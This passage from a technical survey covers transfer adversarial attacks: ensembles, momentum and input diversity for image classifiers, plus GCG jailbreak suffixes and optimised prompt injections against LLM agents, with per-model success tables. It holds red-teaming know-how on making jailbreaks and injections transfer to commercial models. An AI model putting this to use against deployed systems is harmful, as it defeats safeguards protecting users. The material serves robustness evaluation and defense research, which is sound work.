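| Attack (any wrong class) | Mean on four transformers | Benchmark's average |
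|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Plain averaging of four surrogates | 54.4% | 66.8% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 67.1% |
| SMER | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| CWA | 39.7% | 59.7% |
| MBA | 71.0% | 74.1% |

Using four surrogates instead of one more than doubles the success rate on the transformers, but the table doesn't support the claim about weights. Only SMER beats plain averaging on the transformers, by 0.9 points on 1,000 photographs. CWA is almost 15 points worse. On the benchmark's own average, only AdaEA beats plain averaging, by 0.3 points.

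MBA, which attacks many sampled versions of a surrogate, does far better than plain averaging. Its advantage doesn't come from favoring some surrogates over others, so it is evidence for using more varied surrogates rather than for weighting them unequally.

Some other ways to vary the surrogates with little extra compute work less well. Ghost Networks, which creates variants of a surrogate by randomly disabling parts of it, fools the transformers 24.7% of the time on average, barely more than MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone. It fools Inception-v3 only 51.6% of the time, a low rate for a model that is supposed to be one of the surrogates, so the benchmark's results for this method may come from ResNet-50 alone.

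CWA's poor result is surprising, since Liu and colleagues relied on it for their scaling study, but the two tests were very different. The benchmark used four surrogates and ten steps, and it accepted any wrong class. Liu and colleagues used up to 64 surrogates and 40 steps with half the budget, and they aimed for a particular class. With only four surrogates, the gradients may not cancel each other enough to make CWA's correction worthwhile. Plain averaging is the better starting point for a small ensemble, and a tester with dozens of surrogates should compare the two methods.

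In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, AdaEA, beat plain averaging by 18.5 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, but by only 3.0 points on ImageNet photographs.

AdaEA gives a surrogate more weight if its gradient also raises the loss of the other surrogates, and it ignores parts of the image where the surrogates' gradients differ sharply. Chen and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two transformers, whose gradients differ a great deal. The benchmark's surrogates are all convolutional, so AdaEA may have had smaller differences to correct.

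The weight given to each surrogate matters much more when the attacker can query the target. Cai and colleagues start with equal weights on 20 surrogates. If the attack fails, they raise or lower one surrogate's weight at a time and use the target's scores to choose which version to keep. On VGG-19, their targeted success rate rose from 54% with equal weights to 96% within 50 queries. Two of the surrogates were other VGG models, so the search may just have shifted weight towards the models most similar to the target. An attacker who can't query the target has no comparable way to learn which surrogates should get more weight.

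One experiment by Cai and colleagues separates the effect of tuning the weights from the effect of making repeated attempts. They saved the series of altered images that their search had produced against VGG-19, then tried the images one after another on six other models. On a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% to 63% over the series. They had not tuned the weights for that transformer, so the gain came from making many different attempts.

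### Which models to include

The composition of an ensemble can matter more than its size. Chen and colleagues varied the mix of surrogates on CIFAR-10 and tested the attacks on three convolutional networks and three transformers. These are their results with plain averaging:

| Surrogates | Mean on convolutional targets | Mean on transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional | 51% | 11% |
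| Three convolutional, one transformer | 57% | 22% |
| Two convolutional, two transformers | 32% | 24% |
| One convolutional, three transformers | 44% | 54% |
| Three transformers | 37% | 70% |

Adding a transformer to the three convolutional networks improved the attack on both kinds of target. But adding a convolutional network to the three transformers lowered success on transformer targets from 70% to 54%. When surrogates are weighted equally, each new one reduces the influence of the others, which weakens the attack if the others resemble the target more closely.

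Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way. That may be right, but whether the surrogates and target belong to the same model family also explains much of the table. The three transformer targets were larger versions of the transformers used as surrogates. Plain averaging fooled one of these targets, Swin-S, at least 71% of the time when the ensemble included its smaller version, Swin-T, and never more than 39% of the time when it didn't.

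If a tester knows what the target is built on, the first surrogate should be the most similar model available. The tester should add dissimilar models only if they improve results on a held-out model. If the target's design is unknown, a mixed ensemble is safer because it is more likely to include a model similar to the target.

### Suffixes built on several language models

A varied ensemble is harder to assemble for text than for images. GCG's gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, so attackers can easily add two models' gradients only if both models divide text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco models, all fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. An ensemble of such closely related models usually helps transfer least.

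For their main transfer test, Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on two Vicuna models and once on those two plus two Guanaco models, each time with 25 harmful requests. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. The targets were the 2023 versions of commercial models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
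| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from two Vicunas | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from two Vicunas and two Guanacos | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures are in the bottom row, which Zou and colleagues call an ensemble. This is an ensemble of suffixes, so the figures don't measure what an ensemble of surrogates can do. The researchers tried the three suffixes and the joined one in turn, and counted a request as a success if any of the four worked. Four independent attacks that each worked 20% of the time would score 59% under this rule. For PaLM-2, they also checked eight responses to each prompt and needed only one to comply, so a single request could get up to 32 chances.

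With the two Guanacos added, success on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, but success on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. This is weak evidence about ensemble size. The larger ensemble also contained a new kind of model, and it produced only one suffix, while the smaller ensemble's results came from the better of two. Another run of the same search might have given quite different numbers.

Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and returned a request for clarification.

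In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used 13 open models to test how widely such suffixes transfer. They built three suffixes on each of three ensembles that Zou and colleagues had recommended, which contained one, two and four models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful responses.

Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero for all three ensembles, including the one with four surrogates. Developers had trained these three models on comparisons between better and worse responses, not only on examples of good ones.

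Meade and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the earlier ones and reproduced some of those, including transfer to GPT-3.5, so "failed replication" would be too strong a term. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they dispute that GCG reliably produces suffixes that work on most other models.

Some of the attacks that failed to transfer had hardly worked on the surrogate. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues built on Llama2-13B raised that model's harmful responses by only 4 points on average. When they attacked Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B together, two of the three suffixes got no harmful responses from either model. They stress that suffixes did not transfer between these two models even though both belong to the same family, but a suffix that hardly works on its own surrogate has little effect to transfer. A tester should confirm that an attack works on the surrogates before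 drawing conclusions from its failure on the target.

Meade and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether a tester can build a surrogate closely related to the target. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B on responses from the finished chat model. The copy refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the original but was much easier to break with an adversarial suffix. The original still resisted suffixes from every other model and ensemble in the study, including the copy.

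Imitation worked well when Papernot and colleagues built a surrogate for a hosted digit classifier, but it seems less dependable for a chatbot. The chatbot's surrogate learned when to refuse, but it did not learn to keep refusing under attack.

### Transfer within and across model families

More recently, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted GCG to prompt injection attacks on agents that handle email, banking, travel bookings and team messages (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, June 2026). The attack surrounds a hidden instruction with optimized text, and a program checks whether the agent carries out the instruction. They optimized some attacks for a single task and others for many tasks at once, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then tried them on seven other models.

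| Target | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The attacks kept much of their strength within the Qwen family, even on a model with almost sixty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. They nearly always failed on models outside the family, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. Hofer and colleagues tried only injections that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so a typical attack would probably have succeeded less often. This selection may also help explain why they found transfer within a family when Meade and colleagues did not, since many of the Llama 2 suffixes Meade and colleagues tested had failed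 on their own surrogates. The studies also had different goals, since Meade and colleagues sought harmful answers while Hofer and colleagues sought particular actions.

Attacks built for many tasks did worse on the surrogate than attacks built for one task, but better on all three larger Qwen models and on Gemini, which fits the comparison with training data. Varying the tasks may reduce overfitting even when an attacker has only one surrogate. Hofer and colleagues did not set out to test this, and selecting injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B could have affected the two columns differently.

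GPT-5 had weaknesses that the Qwen attacks mostly missed. Hofer and colleagues found them by attacking it directly with TAP, a method in which one language model writes injections and revises them after seeing the target's responses. Its attempts succeeded about 5% of the time. When they optimized the injections for many tasks and repeated the process four times, at least one attempt worked in 30% of the test cases.

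Whether an attack transfers between model families also seems to depend on the kind of attack. The ordinary-language injections that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' competition often worked on models from other families, but GCG's strings look like noise and are more likely to depend on how one family processes particular tokens.

GCG may not need the gradients that make open surrogates attractive. Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and left the rest of the search unchanged. In two of the four task areas, the random version succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 33% of the time, and the gradient version about 25%. If this holds more widely, attackers could build text ensembles from models with different vocabularies, because they would no longer have to add up the gradients. They could instead propose a change to the text, measure each model's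 loss, and average the losses.

None of these language-model studies varies the number of surrogates while keeping everything else the same, so they do not establish whether the scaling trend from image classifiers also holds for text. They also give no transfer rates for models released in late 2026. To test the trend properly, researchers would draw several random ensembles of each size from a varied pool of open models. They would give every ensemble the same number of search steps, generate the same number of attacks from each, and score each attack separately on models outside the pool.

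## Keeping the attack from overfitting the surrogate

Adding surrogates is one way to limit overfitting, but an attacker may have only one suitable model. Developers who can't get more training data change how they train instead, for example by using an optimizer that smooths out erratic steps or by making small random changes to each training image. Dong and colleagues suggested that attackers could copy such techniques.

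### Momentum

At each step, I-FGSM uses only the current gradient. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, the attack moves that pixel back and forth and much of the movement cancels out. Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running sum of past gradients, and took the direction of each step from the sum. Their method is called MI-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\Big\}$$

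The sum $g$ starts at zero. The denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same overall size, so one unusually steep step can't dominate the sum. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old sum carries over. At $\mu = 0$ the method is I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ it adds up all the gradients so far.

Suppose that one pixel's normalized gradients over three steps are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.4. (Real values would be far smaller, because the absolute values add up to 1 over the whole image.)

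| Step | Normalized gradient | I-FGSM moves the pixel | Running sum ($\mu = 1$) | MI-FGSM moves the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | up | 0.4 | up |
| 2 | −0.2 | down | 0.2 | up |
| 3 | +0.4 | up | 0.6 | up |

After three steps, I-FGSM has raised the pixel by one step and MI-FGSM has raised it by three. A smaller decay factor gives earlier gradients less weight. With $\mu = 0.25$, the second sum would be −0.1, so the pixel would go down at that step, as it does under I-FGSM.

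In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 17.7% to 37.4%. The gain was smaller in absolute terms on ViT, where success rose from 7.5% to 14.5%. MI-FGSM, the attack with momentum, beat one-step FGSM on all seven ordinary targets and still fooled the surrogate 99.9% of the time. An attacker who uses momentum therefore no longer has to choose between an attack that works on the surrogate and one that transfers.

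Dong and colleagues also tried decay factors from 0 to 2 and got the best transfer at about 1. As they increased the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM transferred less and less well, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. This is good evidence for the overfitting account, because the extra steps reduced transfer only for the attack that follows every local bend in the surrogate's loss.

They offer two explanations for the improvement. The first is that a steadier direction carries the image past small regions where the loss is high on the surrogate but not on other models. To support this, they measured the angle between successive changes to the image and found that MI-FGSM changed direction less than I-FGSM. The second is that momentum makes the total perturbation larger. In the example above, MI-FGSM moves the pixel three times as far within the same budget, and Szegedy and colleagues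 had already shown on images of digits that enlarging a perturbation helps it transfer.

Perturbation size can't fully explain why MI-FGSM transfers well. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full budget, so MI-FGSM's perturbations can hardly be larger, yet they transfer better. Size may well explain part of MI-FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM, though. Measuring how much would require comparing the two methods at equal average perturbation size.

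### Input diversity

A developer who shifts, crops or resizes training images at random makes it harder for a model to memorize accidental details of each one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied the same idea to the attack. Each step works as follows:

1. With probability $p$, which is 0.5 in most of their experiments, the attack makes a transformed copy of the current image. It resizes the image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 329 by 329, then pads it with zeros to 330 by 330, placing it at random within the frame. Otherwise it uses the image as it is.
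2. It gives the copy to the surrogate and computes the loss.
3. It traces the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels.
4. It moves those pixels by one small step, within the usual budget.

In symbols, the update is the same as for I-FGSM except that the gradient comes from a transformed image $T(x_t^{adv}; p)$:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(T(x_t^{adv}; p), y)\big)\Big\}$$

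The finished adversarial example has its original size, because only the gradient calculation uses the resized copies.

Xie and colleagues draw only one random size and position per step, so any averaging of the gradient over sizes and positions happens across the steps of the attack. Combining the method with momentum makes this averaging explicit, because the running sum then contains gradients from many differently transformed copies of the image. Changes that raise the loss at most sizes and positions build up in the sum, while those that raise it only at one exact size and position tend to cancel out.

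Xie and colleagues tested this on 5,000 photographs that every network in the study classified correctly, with a budget of 15/255. These are their results with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The last column is for a version of Inception-v3 trained partly on adversarial examples.

| Attack | ResNet-152 (the surrogate) | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-v3, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.2% | 34.4% | 28.5% | 12.4% |
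| I-FGSM | 99.1% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 5.4% |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 99.2% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| I-FGSM with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.0% | 50.1% | 44.1% | 18.2% |
| I-FGSM with both | 99.2% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 35.2% |

Xie and colleagues describe input diversity and momentum as two completely different ways of reducing overfitting, and the results on Inception-v4 suggest that they are right. Input diversity alone adds 31.8 points to I-FGSM, momentum alone adds 26.9, and the two together add 59.3, about the sum of the separate gains. If both methods removed the same overfitting, the second would add little to the first.

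Success on a single surrogate was already so close to 100% that input diversity couldn't noticeably change it. The effect is easier to see when the attacker must fool six networks at once. With Inception-v3 held out as the target, input diversity lowered I-FGSM's success on the six surrogates from 96.6% to 88.9% but raised its success on the target from 43.7% to 69.9%. Similarly, measures against overfitting in training often make a model fit its training data less closely but do better on new data.

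Raising the probability $p$ increases success on held-out models and reduces it on the surrogates. Xie and colleagues recommend transforming the image at every step ($p = 1$) if the target is likely to differ considerably from any existing network. They also tried rotating and flipping images, but resizing and padding transferred best.

They reran leading defenses from a 2017 competition that an ensemble version of MI-FGSM had won, and reported that adding input diversity raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%. But three of the six models in that average were also among the eight surrogates, and the attack fooled them over 90% of the time with or without input diversity. On the other three, which were the competition's top defenses, average success rose from 35.7% to 51.4%. Input diversity therefore improved transfer by more than the overall average suggests, though the attack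 succeeded less often on models that weren't surrogates. The biggest improvement, 24 points, was against a defense that itself resizes and pads images at random, so the attack had in effect been optimized against it.

### Averaging over nearby points and looking for flat regions

Later methods average gradients within each step. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) corrects the gradient at the current image using the average gradient at random points around it, and the gradient relevance attack (GRA) adds a penalty for pixels whose gradients keep changing sign. Other methods look for a flat region, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. PGN does this by penalizing steep gradients, while MEF looks for an image whose worst nearby point still has a high loss. The reasoning is that the target's loss resembles the surrogate's but doesn't match it exactly, so an image in the middle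 of a broad plateau of the surrogate's loss is more likely to keep a high loss on the target than one on a narrow peak.

The table shows how these methods performed in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Every attack uses ResNet-50 as its only surrogate and takes ten steps. The third column is the mean over the four vision transformers, calculated from the benchmark's results. The last column is the benchmark's own average over thirteen models, including five defenses and the surrogate.

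| Attack | Inception-v3 | Mean on four transformers | Benchmark's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 12.3% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 57.1% | 40.5% | 49.6% |
| Variance tuning | 57.3% | 46.7% | 52.7% |
| GRA | 81.9% | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| PGN | 85.5% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| MEF | 91.4% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 91.2% |

OPS, the best of them, extends input diversity by combining many transformations with random perturbations. With one surrogate, it fools the transformers 94.8% of the time. The plain ensemble discussed earlier used four surrogates and ordinary momentum, and fooled them 54.4% of the time. Someone testing image classifiers in limited time should probably improve the attack method before collecting more models.

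Every attack runs for ten steps, but the later ones compute several gradients per step, so the comparison somewhat favors them. Extra computation alone doesn't explain their advantage, however, because plain I-FGSM transferred worse with more steps.

Newer methods aren't always better. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM both came after variance tuning but average only 36.3% and 39.9%, about the same as MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons, in which researchers tested a new method against weak alternatives and left out the strongest ones.

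### When input diversity makes transfer worse

The surrogate in that benchmark had ordinary training. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) asked whether input diversity also helps when the surrogate has had adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Such surrogates are popular because attacks built on them transfer unusually well, probably because these surrogates rely on patterns that other classifiers also use.

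Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, with and without input diversity, and tested the results on four ordinary classifiers of different designs. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, input diversity raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. The rate fell on all four targets, by amounts ranging from 5 points on Inception-v3 to 16 on ConvNeXt-B. As the attack transforms the image more often, the success rate rises with the ordinary surrogate and falls with the adversarially trained one.

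The adversarially trained surrogate was still the better choice, since it beat the ordinary one even with input diversity. Input diversity only weakened a strong attack. This matters most when evaluating a defense, because a needlessly weak attack makes the target look safer than it is.

Two surrogates may differ in many ways besides their training, so Jiang and Chen also compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. They tested attacks made with each version on the transformer Swin-B.

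| Perturbation budget in training | Without input diversity | With input diversity | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Even very light adversarial training reversed the effect of input diversity on Swin-B. On a second target, ViT-B, input diversity made almost no difference at the two smallest training budgets and was clearly harmful only at 2/255 and above.

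### Bias, variance and the limits of the explanation

Jiang and Chen explain the reversal as a trade-off between bias and variance. A surrogate's gradient contains a useful signal, which other models share, and noise, which changes erratically with tiny changes to the image. Averaging over transformed copies reduces variance by removing noise. But resizing also blurs the image, which adds bias by pushing the gradient away from its original direction. The reduction in noise is worth the bias for an ordinary classifier, whose gradient is noisy, but an adversarially trained one has little noise to remove, so the transformations mostly add bias.

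They also put this in a simplified mathematical model. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise, both measured as squared lengths, and assume that the signal points in the direction that would fool the target. The attack's alignment with that direction, where 1 is perfect, is

$$\text{without input diversity: } \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}} \qquad\qquad \text{with input diversity: } c\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho+q}}$$

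Here $c$ is the cosine of the angle through which resizing turns the signal, and $q$ is the fraction of the noise that remains, relative to the signal, after averaging. Input diversity helps if

$$\rho < \frac{c^2 - q}{1 - c^2}$$

With the invented values $c = 0.97$ and $q = 0.1$, the threshold is about 14. Jiang and Chen measured $\rho$ as 1.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37.3 for the adversarially trained one. Input diversity would then raise the alignment from 0.71 to 0.92 for the ordinary network and lower it from 0.99 to 0.97 for the adversarially trained one. As $\rho$ grows, both square roots approach 1 and only the loss from $c$ remains, so in this model input diversity must eventually reduce the alignment.

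Measurements on real classifiers partly support the explanation. Jiang and Chen averaged the gradient over 20 random transformations and compared the variance of that average with the variance of a single ordinary gradient. Averaging reduced the variance on all six ordinary surrogates, to about 6% of its original value on ResNet-50. Averaging increased the variance on eight of the nine adversarially trained surrogates, because the random transformations added more noise than averaging removed. The bias was similar in both groups.

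Another experiment separated resizing from shifting. On adversarially trained surrogates, resizing made the attack about 9.7 points worse and shifting made it about 2.3 points worse. This fits the explanation, since shifting an image doesn't blur it. On ordinary surrogates, both helped, shifting more than resizing.

Jiang and Chen acknowledge several gaps in this explanation. Real gradients don't follow the linear model behind the formula. When they estimated a threshold from a version of the model that better matched the attack, it predicted the direction of the effect for only two of seven new surrogates. The variance measurements used 20 transformations at once, but the attack draws only one per step. The ResNet-50 with the largest training budget, 8/255, is a counterexample. Its gradient is as noisy as an ordinary classifier's, so input diversity should have helped, but it made the attack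 6.6 points worse.

The effect was smaller on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, input diversity changed success rates by no more than 1.5 points at the usual resizing setting. Jiang and Chen did not test ensembles that mix ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, which an attacker who wants variety might well build.

They also propose a quick check that an attacker can run on the surrogate alone. The attacker measures how closely the gradient at an image agrees with the gradients at slightly altered versions of it, and turns input diversity off if the agreement is very high. They fixed the rule and its predictions in advance, and it gave the right direction for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, though one of those effects was too small to distinguish from zero. On CIFAR-100 it was right for three of seven. Overall, the check was right in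 21 of 27 cases, as was the simpler rule of turning input diversity off for any adversarially trained surrogate. Someone who knows how the surrogate was trained therefore gains nothing from the check. Trying the attack with and without input diversity on a held-out model would be more direct than either rule.

### What carried over to text

Reducing overfitting helped image researchers so much because their attack already fooled the surrogate almost every time but transferred badly. Attacks on language models often start with a weaker search, which may fail even on the surrogate. A technique borrowed from images can then raise the success rate by improving the search, without making the attack less dependent on the surrogate. Telling these two effects apart requires measuring success on both the surrogate and the target.

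Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, added momentum to GCG, the token-by-token search for adversarial suffixes. They tested it on 100 harmful requests with two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. With a separate suffix for each request, momentum raised the success rate on Vicuna from 75.0% to between 76.0% and 76.6%, depending on the decay factor. The average gain of about 1.3 points is roughly the size of the variation between runs. A decay factor of 0.8, however, lowered the rate to 72.4%.

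Momentum looked more useful when one suffix had to work on many requests. The average success rate on Vicuna rose from 38.1% to 48.6%, although results varied by 9 to 15 points between runs. The gain on Mistral was about 3 points.

Zhang and Wei also ran a small transfer test between the two models:

| Target | No attack | GCG | GCG with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.0% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
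| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 46.0% | 51.3% |

They conclude that momentum improves transfer, but the evidence is weak. The gains are only 1 and 5 points, whereas momentum more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM on Inception-v3, and they don't report run-to-run variation for this test. Mistral also complied with 42.5% of the requests without any attack, so it is a poor target for measuring whether an attack works.

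Several things could explain why momentum does less for text. An image changes only slightly at each step, so past gradients are still relevant. GCG replaces whole tokens, so a gradient from several replacements ago was computed for a rather different string. GCG also uses the gradient only for its shortlist, and if a random shortlist can work about as well, as Hofer and colleagues found, smoothing the gradient can't help much. Finally, Zhang and Wei were interested in speed and ran only 20 steps instead of the usual 500, so their attacks may not have had time to overfit.

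Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, adapted two methods from image transfer attacks. Image attackers use such methods because the surrogate's gradient is an imperfect guide to how the target will respond. Attacks on text have a similar problem even without a separate target, since a model's gradient only imperfectly predicts how that same model will respond when a token is replaced. They reasoned that methods for narrowing the first gap might also narrow the second.

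The first method reduces the part of the gradient that comes through a network's residual modules. Each block of the network adds the output of a residual module, which computes something new, to the block's input, which a skip connection passes along unchanged. Image researchers had found that attacks transfer better with this reduction. Li and colleagues applied it directly to GCG and raised its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 38% to 62%. They found that the gradients through the residual module and the skip connection pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks, and that the skip connections had much more influence on the attack's loss. Reducing the skip connections' gradients instead brought the success rate down to zero.

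The second method, the intermediate-level attack, measures how an existing adversarial example changed the network's internal activations, then pushes them further in the same direction. When Li and colleagues applied it to GCG without changes, the share of attacks that produced the exact target text fell from 54% to 44%. Across the activations as a whole, the direction was a worse guide to the loss than the ordinary gradient, but at some token positions it was a better one. A version that used the direction only at selected positions raised the share to 70%, and combining both adapted methods raised it to 87%.

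These results are on the surrogate. Li and colleagues ran one transfer test, in which they used suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat to attack GPT-3.5-Turbo. They ran each method ten times, and each run produced a single suffix for many requests.

| Average success over ten runs | GCG | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (the surrogate) | 26.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38.3% | 45.2% |

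Ordinary GCG did better on the target than on the surrogate, so its main problem here was a weak search. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been easier to attack, and the two rows use different numbers of requests. The combined method more than doubled success on the surrogate but raised success on the target by only 7 points. By contrast, momentum in image attacks hardly changed success on the surrogate but greatly improved transfer. So the combined method mostly improved the search, and there is little sign that it reduced overfitting.

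Success rates varied widely between runs. On the surrogate, the ten GCG suffixes ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the GCG suffixes ranged from 24% to 48% and the combined method's suffixes from 35% to 81%. Because these ranges overlap, someone who ran each method once could easily have picked the worse one.

Neither study tested input diversity or a search for flat regions. The closest equivalent for text may be to build one attack on many different requests or tasks, which seemed to help Hofer and colleagues' prompt injections transfer. But a suffix doesn't always depend heavily on the request it was built for. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG suffixes still succeeded 51% of the time when moved to other prompts on an undefended Mistral model.

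Another common remedy for overfitting is to save a model at several points during training and keep the version that does best on held-out data. Zhang and Wei's results suggest that this could matter more for suffixes than momentum does. With ordinary GCG on Vicuna, the average success rate was 38.1%, but the best suffix from any point in each run averaged 72.7%. The second figure is too optimistic because they chose the best suffix using the same requests on which they reported its success. A tester could choose among saved suffixes with one held-out model and one set of requests, then measure success on the real target with another set.

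## Predicting transfer between image classifiers

Trying an attack on a held-out model shows whether it transfers to that model, but not why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most involve something a tester could measure before building an attack.

### Shared adversarial directions

If a perturbation only has to point roughly along the gradient, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, there should be many ways to fool a classifier on the same image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count them by looking for successful perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none was a combination of the others. Together, such perturbations span an adversarial subspace. They limited each perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) instead of its largest change to any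 pixel.

If the loss rises in a straight line near the original image, geometry limits how many such perturbations there can be. Suppose that fooling the model takes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest rise in loss possible for a given length. The number of perturbations at right angles that achieve this is at most

$$k = \min\big\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\big\}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. An attack that needs half of the largest rise has at most four such directions, but one that needs only a tenth has up to 100.

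On MNIST digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions for a small, fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15 directions on the first and 2 on the second, though random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time. The perturbations were large, with a maximum length of 5, which is enough to change all 784 pixels by 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale, almost three times the common limit of 16/255.

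They also measured how far an image must move before each model changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the two changed their answers at points closer to each other than to the original image. With two neural networks, an image had to move 1.64 on average to fool the first, and the second changed its answer within about 0.32 of that point. An early form of adversarial training widened this gap only to 0.63. An attacker who moves an image somewhat further than is needed to fool the surrogate will therefore often fool the target too, as Szegedy and colleagues had found when they enlarged their perturbations.

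But two models can both be easy to fool without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pair had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear classifier can't use this clue because it weighs each pixel separately, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two pixels together. Trained on the same altered images, the two models learned different things. Both were still easy to fool, but neither model's attack worked on the other.

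### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived measures of transfer from the same straight-line approximation. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the surrogate's and the target's gradients with respect to the pixels. An attacker who can move the image by a total length $\epsilon$ does best on the surrogate by moving it along $g_s$. The target's loss then rises by about

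$$\Delta J_t \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length $\lVert g_t \rVert$ measures how sensitive the target is to any attack, whatever the surrogate. The cosine measures gradient alignment. It equals 1 in a white-box attack, so it gives the share of a white-box attack's effect that survives the transfer.

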